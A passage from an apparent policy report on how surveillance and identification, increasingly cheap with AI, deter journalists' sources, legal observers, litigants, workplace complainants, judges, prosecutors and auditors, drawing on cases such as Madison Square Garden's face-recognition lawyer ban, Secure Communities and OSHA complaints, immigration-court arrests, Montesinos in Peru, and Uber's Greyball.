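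Interviews in the months after the Natanson search offer similar evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Journalists say unprecedented FBI raid on reporter's home will have 'widespread ramifications'* (2026) draws on conversations with more than a dozen reporters and editors. Six said sources seemed more skittish, and one editor described a source who had talked to a reporter at length before the raid and then fell silent. Seven were relying more on in-person meetings or pen and paper. But a few national security reporters had noticed no difference, and several journalists said their sources were indignant rather than intimidated. The Reporters Committee campaigns against such searches, and it interviewed too few people to show how common these reactions are. Many of the reporters also blamed the administration's wider hostility to the press, so the raid may explain only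 part of the change.

A fall in coverage is easiest to see in Natanson's own work. She had written more than 200 articles in the year before the search. In an interview after a conference in March, she said she had published no original reporting since 9 January and that her tip line had "completely dried up" (Nieman Reports' *A Tip Line, a Crackdown, and a Chilling Effect* (2026)). She used to receive between dozens and over 100 tips a day. Fear may explain the drop, but so may the FBI's seizure of the devices that held her contacts.

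Her sources had reason to reconsider speaking to her. Before the search, the government was known to have charged one of more than 1,200 sources, a rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a source following the deterrence formula would speak unless the harm from punishment was more than 1,000 times the benefit of speaking. If agents could read her devices, they would be much more likely to identify sources, even though she took few notes and labelled sources by agency instead of by name. The court's ruling prevents agents from reading the devices for now, but it reassures only sources who have heard of it and trust it to last.

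The FBI's search of Natanson's home has not stopped people in Washington from talking to reporters, even about the agency's director. In April 2026, three months after the search, more than two dozen unnamed people told The Atlantic that the director, Kash Patel, was known to drink until he was obviously drunk. Patel denies it and has sued the magazine.

That example is weaker evidence about stories with few witnesses. Many people had seen or heard about Patel's alleged behaviour, so the story could be reported even if most of them kept quiet. Many of the people who contacted Natanson's tip line told her they had never done anything like this before, and a raid is likely to frighten such people off. Front-page leaks come disproportionately from people willing to take the risk, and nobody can count the stories that reporters never heard. A better test would compare how many articles relied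 on unnamed officials before and after January 2026, separating big political stories from routine coverage of government agencies.

### Observers and people who film officials

Legal observers are volunteers, often lawyers or law students, who attend protests and arrests to record what officers do. Other people film with their phones. According to the report that Schneier cites, the Department of Homeland Security uses face recognition and social-media monitoring on legal observers, journalists and protesters.

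Observers are easier to identify than a journalist's source. They stand in plain view of the officers they are watching, who may have cameras. They may also have driven there, and local police departments in the US already use Flock cameras to track number plates. In the past, an officer who wanted to know who was filming usually had to ask or find a reason to detain the person, but face recognition can let the officer identify them without doing either.

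AI changes the most for observers, such as bystanders who film the police. Prosecutors could find Perez-Lugones through access logs because he was one of a limited number of people with a clearance, but there is no such list for bystanders in a crowd. Filming the police in public is generally lawful in the United States, so an officer who learns an observer's name may have no lawful way to punish them for it. An agency could still store the name or consult it when the person applies for a visa or a government job. Nobody appears to have measured whether this leads fewer people to film officers.

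Some observers can avoid the risk by giving their footage to a reporter or posting it anonymously. The video may be just as persuasive to the public without their name, but a court usually wants a witness to confirm the time and place of the recording, and that witness normally has to give a name.

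## Lawyers, litigants and complainants

A civil complaint usually names the plaintiff and the lawyer who filed it, and the company being sued receives a copy. In the deterrence formula, their chance of being identified is already 100%, so AI cannot raise it. Whether they sue then depends on how much the opponent can make them lose. Companies have had few lawful ways to punish lawyers who work for somebody else, but face recognition gave one New York company a cheap way to do so.

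### The ban at Madison Square Garden

Madison Square Garden Entertainment runs Radio City Music Hall, the Beacon Theatre and the Manhattan arena where the Knicks basketball team plays. In July 2022, under its chief executive James Dolan, it decided to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it. According to the state's bar association, NYSBA (2023), the company reserved the right to exclude every lawyer at the firms representing its opponents, and to stop them from buying tickets for anyone else.

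The company put these lawyers on an "attorney exclusion list", using photographs from their firms' websites. Cameras compare visitors' faces with the list, and guards stop anyone who matches. Face recognition makes very few errors on posed, well-lit portraits like these, so the list was easy to build. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, wrote in January 2023 that the policy affected about 90 firms and thousands of lawyers.

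In November 2022 Kelly Conlon accompanied her daughter's Girl Scout troop to the Christmas show at Radio City. Guards turned her away because her firm was suing a restaurant owned by the company that runs the hall, and she waited outside in the rain. She was not working on the case, according to Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers*. The company also removed Alexis Majano from a Knicks game because his firm represented a man injured at a Billy Joel concert. It kept Nicolette Landi out of a Mariah Carey concert, for which her boyfriend had bought her a ticket as a birthday present.

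A ban on whole firms would be hard to enforce without face recognition. Checking the names of ticket buyers would have missed Landi, and no guard can memorise thousands of faces.

The company argued that opposing lawyers might use a visit to question its employees, which legal ethics rules forbid, or to gather evidence outside the normal court process. That concern might justify keeping a lawyer away from staff who had witnessed an accident, but it hardly justifies banning the lawyer's colleagues who had nothing to do with the case.

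### What the New York courts decided

Larry Hutcher had held Knicks season tickets for nearly 50 years when he sued the company on behalf of ticket resellers. The company responded by barring nearly 60 lawyers at his firm (Associated Press, *Lawyer trolls Knicks for 'playoff droughts, postseason failures, and coaching musical chairs'*, 2022). Hutcher and his colleagues then sued over the ban.

They relied on section 40-b of the New York Civil Rights Law, which requires certain venues to admit anyone over 21 who has a ticket and behaves properly. The section lists theatres, music halls, opera houses, concert halls and circuses, but not sports grounds, and in 1942 a court refused to extend it to a baseball park.

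In November 2022 the trial judge, Lyle Frank, ordered the company to admit the lawyers to concerts and shows if they had valid tickets. The ruling, *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2022), left the company free to keep them out of sporting events, to refuse to sell them tickets, and to cancel any ticket until its holder presented it at the door. Frank saw no rational basis for the policy "except to dissuade attorneys from bringing suit". He gave little weight to the company's worry about lawyers attending events alongside thousands of other people.

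In March 2023 an appeals court agreed with Frank's reading of the law but cancelled his order (ABA Journal, *Lawyer banned from Madison Square Garden isn't entitled to injunction*). The court held that the lawyers could claim only the payment the law provides for when a venue breaks it. Hutcher said the payment was $500 and that the court was inviting his firm to collect a cheque each time a guard turned someone away.

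One of his colleagues, Myron Rabij, did collect an award. According to the Law Gazette, the company had turned him away from a Ukrainian rock band's concert at the Hulu Theater, and in June 2023 Frank awarded him $662, including the price of the tickets. If all 60 lawyers at the firm had won $500 once a year, the ban would have cost the company $30,000 a year, but it could avoid most of that by cancelling the tickets beforehand.

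Hutcher's firm later dropped its case because the ticket resellers' lawsuit, which had caused the ban, was over. The firm also did not oppose the company's appeal against Rabij's award, and the appeals court reversed the award. According to ABA Journal's *Lawsuits challenging Madison Square Garden's lawyer ban are abating; only 2 remain*, Hutcher said he cared more about letting members of his firm see the Christmas show than about continuing the fight. By then only two lawsuits over the ban remained, one brought by a personal injury firm and the other a proposed class action over the company's collection of biometric data.

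The policy lost the company some goodwill in court. When shareholders sued the company in Delaware, the judge called the policy "the stupidest thing" she had ever read. In February 2023 the company stopped applying the ban to lawyers who were suing Tao Group, a restaurant chain it hoped to sell.

### The liquor regulator and the 2026 bans

New York requires venues with a liquor licence to let in the public. The State Liquor Authority charged that the company was breaking this rule by excluding the lawyers. Dolan called the agency "gangster-like" and went on television with a flyer showing the phone number and email address of the agency's head. The company sued to stop the case and lost.

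The authority nevertheless withdrew the access charges in July 2026. Kost (2026), in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*, reported that three of the company's venues each paid $10,000 for an unrelated violation, an unauthorised corporate change. The authority said it was not endorsing the policy and could still look into future complaints. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for better government, said the authority had appeared to have a strong case and had "essentially capitulated". The Knicks had just won the championship, and Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the Manhattan borough president, suggested in Rubinstein and Kilgannon (2026), *Inquiry Into Dolan's Use of Facial Recognition Ends in Slap on Wrist*, that nobody wanted to cross a winning organisation.

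The company was still banning lawyers that spring. John Scola had sued it on behalf of a New York police officer who said he was seriously injured while working at a boxing match in 2025. Weeks later, Scola received a letter revoking any tickets he held, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026). Noah Shachtman, who investigated the company for *Wired*, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Shocking Secrets of MSG's Surveillance Machine* that its lists also included people who had insulted Dolan on social media. He said the company bans some of them and only watches or warns others.

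The company also tracked people who criticised the system itself. *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* (Cox, 2026) described a document that collected particular activists' comments and tweets against the system.

Madison Square Garden sued Wired for defamation on 16 July 2026 (Ray, 2026, *Wired Slams 'Baseless' Madison Square Garden Defamation Lawsuit*). According to Law360's *MSG Claims Wired Lied In Article About Celebrity 'Risk' List*, the suit concerns an article claiming that the company had surveilled LGBTQ celebrities at its events and kept a list of them. Wired relied on a leaked database with nearly 40,000 entries on prominent people. The company describes the database as a customer relations tool that has nothing to do with surveillance, and Wired stands by its reporting. The lawsuit alone is not evidence of retaliation, since anyone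 may sue over a story they believe is false, but Wired now has to pay lawyers to defend its investigation.

New York City may soon ban the practice. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the mayor's administration and a majority of the city council backed a bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces.

### Does the ban stop people from suing?

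The bar association argues that the ban will make it harder for people with a claim against the company to hire the lawyer they want, because it covers everyone in a firm. A lawyer who has already paid thousands of dollars for season tickets, or who regularly goes to concerts, may decline a case against the company. The association also argues that lawyers who help design such a policy probably break professional rules, including one against methods whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass or harm someone.

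The paper's larger concern is that other companies will copy the idea. For example, a national shopping chain, an airline, a hospital system or a ride-hailing service might refuse to serve lawyers who sue it. In some places a lawyer's family could then lose access to the only nearby food shop, or to a particular doctor.

This is hypothetical, but the reasoning is sound. Being refused service does the most harm when there is no alternative, so a ban from a small town's only hospital could be much worse for a lawyer than a ban from Knicks games. The law would prevent some of these refusals. American hospitals must treat emergencies, for example. But US anti-discrimination law mainly protects people on grounds such as race, religion and disability, and being a lawyer is not one of them. So far the Garden seems to be unusual. Shachtman said that no other venue in the country uses face recognition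 so widely, though he also called the Garden a model for others.

#### Why ban the whole firm?

The total cost of a ban grows with the number of people it covers, while the fee from the case stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a firm could earn $30,000 from an injury case that takes two years, and its lawyers value access to the venues at an average of $300 a year each. Banning only the lawyer who takes the case would cost that lawyer $600, far less than the fee, but banning all 60 lawyers in the firm would cost them $36,000 in total, more than the fee. For a firm with three lawyers, the total would be only $1,800.

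The other 59 lawyers also bear most of the loss and may see little of the fee, so they have a reason to object when the firm decides whether to take the case. Even if most of them never go to the Garden, one senior partner with season tickets could be enough to make a firm turn down a small claim. Because the company lifts the ban when the litigation ends, everyone at the firm has a reason to want a quick settlement.

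The US government used similar pressure on a larger scale in 2025, when President Trump issued executive orders that penalised entire law firms.

#### The missing evidence

Nobody appears to have counted the cases that lawyers have refused because of the ban. The lawyers whose names are known sued anyway, so they are weak evidence about those who didn't. Hutcher's firm filed a second lawsuit, over the ban itself, and Scola sued more than three years after newspapers had made the policy famous.

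Hutcher's decision to drop the case challenging the ban comes closest to evidence that the ban had an effect, since he said he wanted his colleagues to be able to go to the show. But the resellers' case was already over, so the ban did not harm those clients.

Court filings are public, so a researcher could test the claim by comparing how the number of lawsuits against the company changed after July 2022 with the change at similar arenas elsewhere. If the arithmetic above is right, larger firms should have reduced their filings most, particularly for small claims, while small firms that specialise in injuries should have filed as many lawsuits as before. Injury claims are a common kind of lawsuit against an arena, so the overall effect may well be small.

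### Safety complaints and Secure Communities

Deterrence of complaints is easier to measure when a regulator counts complaints and someone else can count the harm that the missing complaints would have prevented. Both counts exist for US workplace safety. The federal regulator, OSHA, inspected fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces it oversaw in 2016, so it relies on workers to point out the dangerous ones. Complaints led to 19% of its inspections between 2006 and 2016.

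Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, studied what happened to these complaints when the government became better at identifying immigrants. Under a programme called Secure Communities, local police had to share the fingerprints of everyone they arrested with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE checked the fingerprints and decided whether to begin deportation proceedings, so an arrest for a minor offence could lead to deportation.

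The programme did not involve OSHA, which is independent of ICE and does not take complainants' fingerprints. But Hispanic workers are more likely than others to be undocumented or to live with someone who is, so many avoid any contact with the government. They had some reason to distrust OSHA, because in 2005 ICE agents posing as OSHA officials had called construction workers at an air force base in North Carolina to a compulsory safety meeting and arrested the undocumented workers who came. Complaints to OSHA from North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers fell substantially afterwards, while complaints from other workplaces stayed about the same.

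#### How the study worked

Counties joined Secure Communities at different times between 2008 and 2013, which let Grittner and Johnson compare counties that had joined with those that had not. They had no record of who worked at each workplace, so they estimated the Hispanic share of workers in each industry in each county. They focused on farming, construction and manufacturing.

Complaints might have fallen in a county for other reasons, such as the recession that began around the same time. Grittner and Johnson therefore looked at the gap in complaints between industries with many Hispanic workers and industries with few, and asked whether it changed when a county joined, compared with counties that had not joined yet. Something that affected all of a county's workers equally would not change the gap. They also checked whether the recession could explain the results.

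They measured complaints by counting the inspections that followed them, since OSHA nearly always inspects after a complaint. They likewise measured injuries by counting the inspections that followed serious ones.

#### Fewer complaints, more injuries

Joining Secure Communities reduced complaints by at least 18% in an industry whose workers were all Hispanic, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. The fall began in the year the county joined and grew over time. Injuries rose by at least 16%, and possibly by as much as 30%, by the same comparison. Few workforces are entirely Hispanic. If the effect is proportional to the Hispanic share of workers, an industry where that share is 30% would have had about 5% fewer complaints and 5% more injuries.

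Fewer complaints and more injuries could have separate causes, but Grittner and Johnson had three reasons to connect them.

- Employers did not seem to have replaced Hispanic workers with new staff, who might have had more accidents because they lacked experience.
- OSHA found more safety violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers after the programme began, as one would expect if employers were spending less on safety.
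- Where a union represented the workers, neither complaints nor injuries changed. A union can help a worker complain to OSHA anonymously.

The evidence from unions is the strongest of these, because it is hard to see why the recession or a change in the type of work would have spared only unionised workers. The rise in violations per visit is less convincing alone, because inspectors would also find more violations per visit if workers complained only about the worst hazards, even if workplaces were no more dangerous. But that would not explain the additional injuries, and if frightened workers also hid their injuries, the true increase in injuries was larger.

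This could happen without retaliation, because employers only had to realise that their workers were less likely to complain. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021), a later version of the paper, came to the same conclusion. According to the campaign group Worksafe, the research also found more minimum wage violations.

Stronger protection seems to have the opposite effect. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studies US states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the legal change explains 14% of the decline in the fatal injury rate between 1979 and 1994.

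Grittner and Johnson provide the best evidence that making people easier to identify can weaken a regulator, and the harm in their study was physical. Their results probably overstate the effect elsewhere, because few people who complain about an employer risk deportation for themselves or a relative. A citizen who fears only for their job would presumably be harder to deter.

### Arrests at immigration courts

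Since May 2025 ICE has arrested many immigrants when they came to hearings at immigration courts, where the government has to justify deporting them. It did not need AI to find them, because the government is a party to every case and knows who is due in court and when.

If someone stays away from court, the judge can order their removal in their absence, and ICE can then deport them. *The Courthouse Trap* (Gong, Balaguera and Coronado, 2026) uses a volunteer's notes to describe a San Diego hearing where a lawyer explained that his Haitian client was too afraid of being detained to attend. The judge ordered the man's removal to Haiti. Volunteers recorded 401 arrests in or near that courthouse between May 2025 and January 2026, including 209 after appointments with ICE in the same building. Gong and colleagues took part in the volunteers' work and openly oppose the arrests, but the count closely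 matched an independent researcher's estimate from government data.

The number of removal orders issued to asylum applicants for missed hearings has risen very quickly, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Asylum Applicant In Absentia Removal Orders* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Average orders per month | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,149 | up 85% |
| 2024 | 1,589 | up 38% |
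| 2025 | 4,179 | up 163% |
| 2026, first three months | 7,029 | up 68% |

Judges issued about 50,000 orders in 2025, although the arrests began only in the last few months of the year. Orders were already rising before then, but at the 2023 growth rate judges would have issued about 35,000.

The whole increase cannot be attributed to fear, because the number of orders also depends on how many cases judges decide. The usual measure therefore divides the orders by the number of judges' initial decisions. According to the GAO, the US government's audit office, that rate was 34% between 2016 and 2023 for people who were not in detention. The GAO also found that the courts do not reliably record who turns up, so there is no good measure of attendance.

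People also miss hearings because notices go to the wrong address or dates change. Gong and colleagues found that the government had unexpectedly reopened old cases and written to people at addresses they had left.

The timing suggests that arrests did play a part. NPR (2025) examined court data from January to November 2025 and found that, in each of the ten cities with the most completed cases, the rate of such orders rose from the summer, when lawyers began to report arrests in the courts. Andrew Arthur told NPR that the numbers appeared to be well above the earlier trend. He is at the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for less immigration, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of the arrests.

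A non-profit group cited by NPR says relatively few people who went to court were arrested, and an immigration lawyer told NPR that most immigrants were still attending. Someone who has heard about arrests but does not know how rare they are may stay away anyway, especially since deportation is a much greater loss than most litigants face.

#### The court rulings

Judges have accepted that the arrests keep people away. In December 2025 Judge P. Casey Pitts ordered ICE to stop them in northern California and Hawaii. The government had argued that courthouse arrests were safer and more orderly. Pitts replied that people stay away to avoid being arrested, however orderly the arrest, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Halt Courthouse Arrests in Northern California, Hawaii*.

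Pitts extended the ban to the whole country in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration from arresting migrants at immigration courts* (2026). By then the government had admitted that the memo it had used to justify the arrests did not apply to immigration courts. He held that the policies also failed to address their "chilling effect" on attendance, according to the local station KIVI-TV.

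A week later, *ICE Flouting Federal Judge's Order to Stop Arresting Immigrants* (Hurowitz, 2026) reported that arrests were continuing at New York courts. On 30 September Judge P. Kevin Castel, in Manhattan, also ruled the policy unlawful nationwide. The government could still appeal, and a law professor quoted in *Federal agents forbidden by judge from arresting immigrants at court hearings* (Jones, 2026) said the case might reach the Supreme Court in 2027.

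It is too early to tell whether attendance will recover. People who stopped going to court because of what they heard may not return until they hear that it is safe, and the reports from July would have given them little reason to think so.

### Hackers hired to read the other side's email

Someone who sues also has to confide in a lawyer. Emails between them may discuss the weaknesses of the case, the lowest settlement the client would accept, and who else has agreed to testify. An opponent who reads these emails can gain an advantage in court and learn the names of people who have not come forward publicly.

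Reuters investigated this trade in 2022. It identified 35 legal cases since 2013 in which Indian hackers had tried to obtain documents from one side, usually by sending emails designed to steal passwords. The reporters also obtained a database of more than 80,000 such emails, sent over seven years to 13,000 targets, including about 1,000 lawyers at 108 law firms. The database shows whom the hackers targeted, but not whether they got in. It covers only some of the companies that sell hacking, so it cannot show how common the practice is.

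Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group that studies digital threats, had already exposed part of the trade in 2020. It linked the Indian company BellTroX to attacks on thousands of people, including journalists and American groups that campaigned against the oil company ExxonMobil over climate change. ExxonMobil denies any involvement.

Some of the people who arranged hacking have gone to prison. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator who hired hackers for his clients, pleaded guilty in New York and was sentenced to 80 months in prison in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge his clients. In 2024 British police arrested a second Israeli investigator, whom the United States accuses of similar hacking. If clients are not taken to court, the legal risk falls mainly on the middlemen, and companies that can pay them have less to fear.

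None of this required AI, and password-stealing emails were cheap long before chatbots. Reading what the hackers stole cost more, but language models have made that cheap too. A buyer who would once have chosen one lawyer could now afford to go through a whole legal team's mail.

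## Judges, prosecutors, inspectors and auditors

A powerful actor already knows the names of judges, chief prosecutors and the heads of audit offices, so surveillance matters for what it reveals about their private lives and plans. Inspectors, like journalists' sources, rely on anonymity, because an unannounced check works only if nobody recognises them.

### How private information becomes pressure

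An actor who wants to sway an official first chooses one whose decision matters. The actor then gathers private information about that person from sources such as phone taps, tax files, location data or informants, and searches it for something that suits the plan.

| Plan | What the actor looks for | What the official notices |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten | A secret, such as an affair | The threat |
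| Bribe | A need, such as debts or a child's university fees | The offer |
| Discredit | Meetings or journeys that look bad out of context | Rumours and news stories |
| Anticipate | Draft decisions, witnesses' names, the timing of a case | Usually nothing |

An official who is threatened or offered a bribe can report it, and one report may expose the whole operation. Someone who uses surveillance only to predict an official's decision gives the official nothing to report, so outsiders probably hear least about this use.

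### Bribes and hidden cameras in Peru

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori. The courts and newspapers kept operating, but he secretly paid many judges and newspapers to do what he wanted. He made people sign receipts for their bribes and filmed many of the meetings, so he had proof against anyone who might turn on him. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out how much he paid in bribes to each institution.

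Montesinos tapped the phones of enemies and allies. Twenty-five screens on his office wall showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places including the courts, Congress and the presidential palace. His agents also hid cameras in a brothel, and he used the recordings for blackmail. Judges mostly received money or favours. One judge on the National Elections Board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and payment for his daughter's education in the United States.

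| Who took the bribes | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of them. Even so, the price was low, at two or three times the official salary for a senior judge.

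Judges were cheap to bribe partly because Montesinos did not need all of them. By 1997 the government had put 73% of the judiciary on provisional terms, which meant it could dismiss them. In the lower courts he could sometimes steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge, and in the Supreme Court he needed only three judges out of five. But any one large television channel could have exposed him, so he had to bribe them all.

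A panel of judges is a good defence against blackmail only while compromising material is hard to find. Suppose a search of a judge's records turns up something usable one time in five. The chance of finding something on at least three judges out of five is about 6%. If a more thorough search succeeds two times in five, that chance rises to about 32%. For a judge who sits alone, the chance only doubles, from 20% to 40%.

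McMillan and Zoido write V(M, J) for the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controlled the media and 0 if he did not, and J is the same for the judges. They argue that V(0, 1) = 0, meaning that obedient judges were worthless to him if television could still show the public what he was doing. Controlling the media alone was worth something, and controlling both was worth more. Controlling the media also left honest judges with nowhere to expose the corrupt ones. The bribes he paid fit this argument, but television owners were much richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have tempted them anyway. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole gap in bribes, since the channels were deep in debt.

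Montesinos's own recordings ended the arrangement. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had not bribed, showed it repeatedly until the large channels followed. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and more than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges. The courts took longer to recover. In a 2001 World Bank survey, 72% of managers in Peru called uncertainty created by the judiciary a very serious obstacle to business.

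Montesinos needed staff to transcribe television news around the clock and summarise how much time each channel gave each politician. Speech recognition and a language model could now do that at very little cost, and could also transcribe and summarise thousands of tapped calls. AI would not have made the bribes cheaper, but it might make blackmail more attractive, since a secret, once found, requires no monthly payments. However, a blackmailed judge has every reason to want the blackmailer gone, whereas Montesinos paid in monthly instalments so that the people he bribed would want the arrangement to continue.

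### Spying on supreme courts in Colombia and Brazil

While Colombia's Supreme Court was investigating politicians, many of them allies of President Álvaro Uribe, for links to paramilitary groups, the intelligence agency DAS was spying on the court. According to Colombia Reports, prosecutors began to discover this in 2008, along with spying on journalists, human rights groups and the opposition. The public prosecutor's office, the Fiscalía General de la Nación, described a criminal enterprise that the President's Office had created. The prosecutors also mentioned former staff of the government's financial intelligence unit, so the spies may have seen bank records as well as intercepted calls.

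The government dissolved DAS in 2011. In April 2015 the Supreme Court sentenced the agency's former director, María del Pilar Hurtado, to 14 years in prison and Uribe's former chief of staff, Bernardo Moreno, to eight (Alsema 2015, *Uribe's former chief of staff and spy chief sentenced to prison*). The court said they had acted with Uribe's acquiescence (Fox News, *Colombia's high court hands down stiff prison sentences to ex-Uribe aides*). Uribe denies knowing about it. Five years later a court in Bogotá ordered the state to compensate Iván Velásquez, a former magistrate, and his family. It overturned a ruling that Moreno had only been doing his job when he received the illegal intelligence (Alsema 2020, *Court sentences Colombia's government over spying scandal*).

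In a more recent case, Brazil's prosecutor general, Gonet Branco (2026), told the Supreme Court in June 2026 that a group inside the intelligence agency ABIN had worked for political ends from mid-2019 to 2022, during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency. The group tracked its targets' phones in real time with a system called First Mile and used what it learned to spread false stories about them. The newspaper O Globo had revealed the use of the system in March 2023.

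*Bolsonaro's 'Parallel Brazilian Intelligence Agency' spied on justices, parliamentarians and journalists* (Fernandes, 2024) lists four Supreme Court justices among the targets. The group also monitored three tax auditors involved in investigating alleged embezzlement in the office of Bolsonaro's son Flávio. In May 2020 it tracked an environmental agency employee who had lost his post a month earlier after reporting illegal mining on indigenous land, according to Brasil de Fato.

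The Week (India)'s *Shadow state* (2024) describes how ABIN operatives followed the movements of Supreme Court justices and then fabricated evidence to link them to organised crime. A smear like this can work without a real secret if it includes enough true detail, such as where a judge was on a given evening, to make the false story believable.

Federal police accused 36 people. Their final report named Bolsonaro and his son Carlos as the leaders, according to Correio Braziliense (2025). Carlos Bolsonaro had earlier blamed the press for a "dirty narrative" without evidence. Much of the material went into the prosecutions over the attempted coup, in which the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and ABIN's former director, Alexandre Ramagem. Gonet Branco asked the Supreme Court to send the rest to a lower court.

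The Supreme Courts of Colombia and Brazil each handled a case about spying on the court itself. Colombia's court sentenced the officials, and Alexandre de Moraes, one of the Brazilian justices whom ABIN had tracked, oversaw the Brazilian investigation. This gives the people convicted a reason to question the outcome. The Colombian compensation ruling is useful partly because a different court made it.

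Neither operation depended on AI. DAS intercepted communications and First Mile located phones, but people still had to study a justice's movements and decide which meetings might look suspicious. Software could now go through months of locations, list every repeated meeting and draft the false report. An intelligence agency has enough staff to do this by hand for a Supreme Court with eleven justices. Automation matters more for targeting tax auditors and environmental officers, because there are thousands of them and an agency would devote much less of an analyst's time to each.

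Sometimes an insider with a password can get judges' private records without advanced surveillance tools. Police searched the premises of four Brazilian tax officials suspected of illegally opening the confidential tax records of Supreme Court justices and their relatives, according to The Brazilian Report's *Tax auditors leaked Supreme Court justices' fiscal records*.

### Learning a prosecutor's plans

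In May 2024 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel had spied on the International Criminal Court (ICC) for nine years. The court was examining alleged war crimes in the Palestinian territories. The reporters spoke to more than two dozen people, including current and former members of Israeli intelligence, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel has been threatening and spying on senior ICC officials*. These sources said Israel had intercepted the calls, messages, emails and documents of many court officials, including the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and his predecessor, Fatou Bensouda.

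Some of the reported pressure was direct. Yossi Cohen, then head of the spy agency Mossad, allegedly threatened Bensouda in secret meetings to stop her opening an investigation, according to Gulf News' *How Israel's Mossad boss threatened former ICC prosecutor*. But much of the value of the surveillance was that it showed what the prosecutors would do next. Abraham and Rapoport (2024), two of the reporters, wrote that it let the Israeli government know Khan's intentions before he announced in May that he was seeking arrest warrants.

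Such knowledge can change the result of a case without anyone threatening the prosecutor. The ICC may act only where a country is unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate a crime itself. A government that knew which incidents the prosecutor was studying could open its own investigations into those incidents and argue that the court had no right to continue.

An agency can spy on a prosecutor's case without tapping the prosecutor's own phone. According to The Times of Israel's *Shin Bet allegedly tapped Palestinian officials with Pegasus*, Israeli agencies also listened to calls between Palestinian politicians about the case, and allegedly used the spyware Pegasus on Palestinian officials. An international prosecutor depends on witnesses and local groups for evidence, and few of them can protect their phones as well as a court can.

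The Israeli prime minister's office denied allegations that Israel interfered with the International Criminal Court (ICC), and no court has tested them. In October 2024 a group of Palestinians filed a criminal complaint in the Netherlands, where the ICC sits, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tackling Israel's Interference with the International Criminal Court* (2024). JURIST's *Netherlands prosecutors to consider allegations of Israel interference with ICC investigation* (2024) reported that Dutch prosecutors said they would consider the complaint.

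The court issued warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, despite the surveillance. Pressure on Khan continued afterwards. *Threats and intimidation stalling top ICC prosecutor's Israel case* (2025) cites a report by the news site Middle East Eye that senior British and American officials pushed the court to withdraw the warrants. Governments can apply that kind of pressure without intercepting communications.

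Going through nine years of calls and emails in several languages would once have required a large team of linguists. Language models can translate and summarise such material, so a government with fewer analysts than Israel could now make use of an interception on this scale, though it would still need a way to intercept the calls and emails.

### Attacks on Poland's auditors

Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) audits government spending. In February 2022 it reported more than 7,000 attempted cyberattacks on over 500 of its devices. The attempts clustered around politically sensitive audits, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish state auditor claims 7,300 cyberattacks made against it* (2022). They peaked after NIK said it would examine the government's attempt to hold the 2020 presidential election by post. NIK's spokesman said the attackers had targeted the phones of everyone from junior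 staff to directors, according to bne IntelliNews' *Poland's state audit body says was target of mass spyware attack*.

The timing suggests that somebody wanted to know what the auditors were finding, but the 7,000 figure is a count of attempts, not infections. NIK had sent devices away to find out whether the attackers had used Pegasus, and within days it said it suspected that Pegasus had infected three phones. Spyware of that kind is expensive, so most of the attempts probably used something cheaper. Government figures dismissed the Pegasus claims as "fake news", and a spokesman for the security service pointed out that NIK's president, Marian Banaś, was facing criminal charges.

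After a change of government, Polish officials disclosed that the state had used Pegasus spyware against more than 500 people. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Antoniuk, a reporter for Recorded Future News, that such transparency was a first in the EU. Banaś completed his 2019–2025 term, and parliament approved his last annual report in August 2025, according to the Supreme Audit Office of Poland. If the attackers hoped to remove him or stop the audits, they failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether any auditor softened a finding.

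AI could lower the cost of the cheaper attacks, which often rely on tricking someone into opening a message. It could also sort the data taken from an infected phone, as it could with a reporter's. No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe an agency using AI to find compromising material on a judge, prosecutor or auditor. Agencies would keep such work secret, but they may also have had little need for AI, since only a few officials matter most.

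### Greyball: showing inspectors a false picture

A company can evade an inspector more easily than it can pressure a judge. It has to recognise the inspector in time and show them something different from what ordinary customers see.

The ride-hailing company Uber built a tool for this called Greyball. The New York Times revealed it in March 2017. According to the newspaper's report, which The Week's *Uber uses a dubiously legal technology called 'Greyball' to avoid the law* summarises, Uber looked for officials in several kinds of data:

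- Location. Uber drew a virtual boundary around government offices and watched for people who often opened and closed the app there.
- Payment. It checked whether a user's credit card was tied to an institution such as a police credit union.
- Phones. Officials bought cheap phones to open new accounts for undercover checks, so Uber employees went to local electronics shops to look up the device numbers of the cheapest models.
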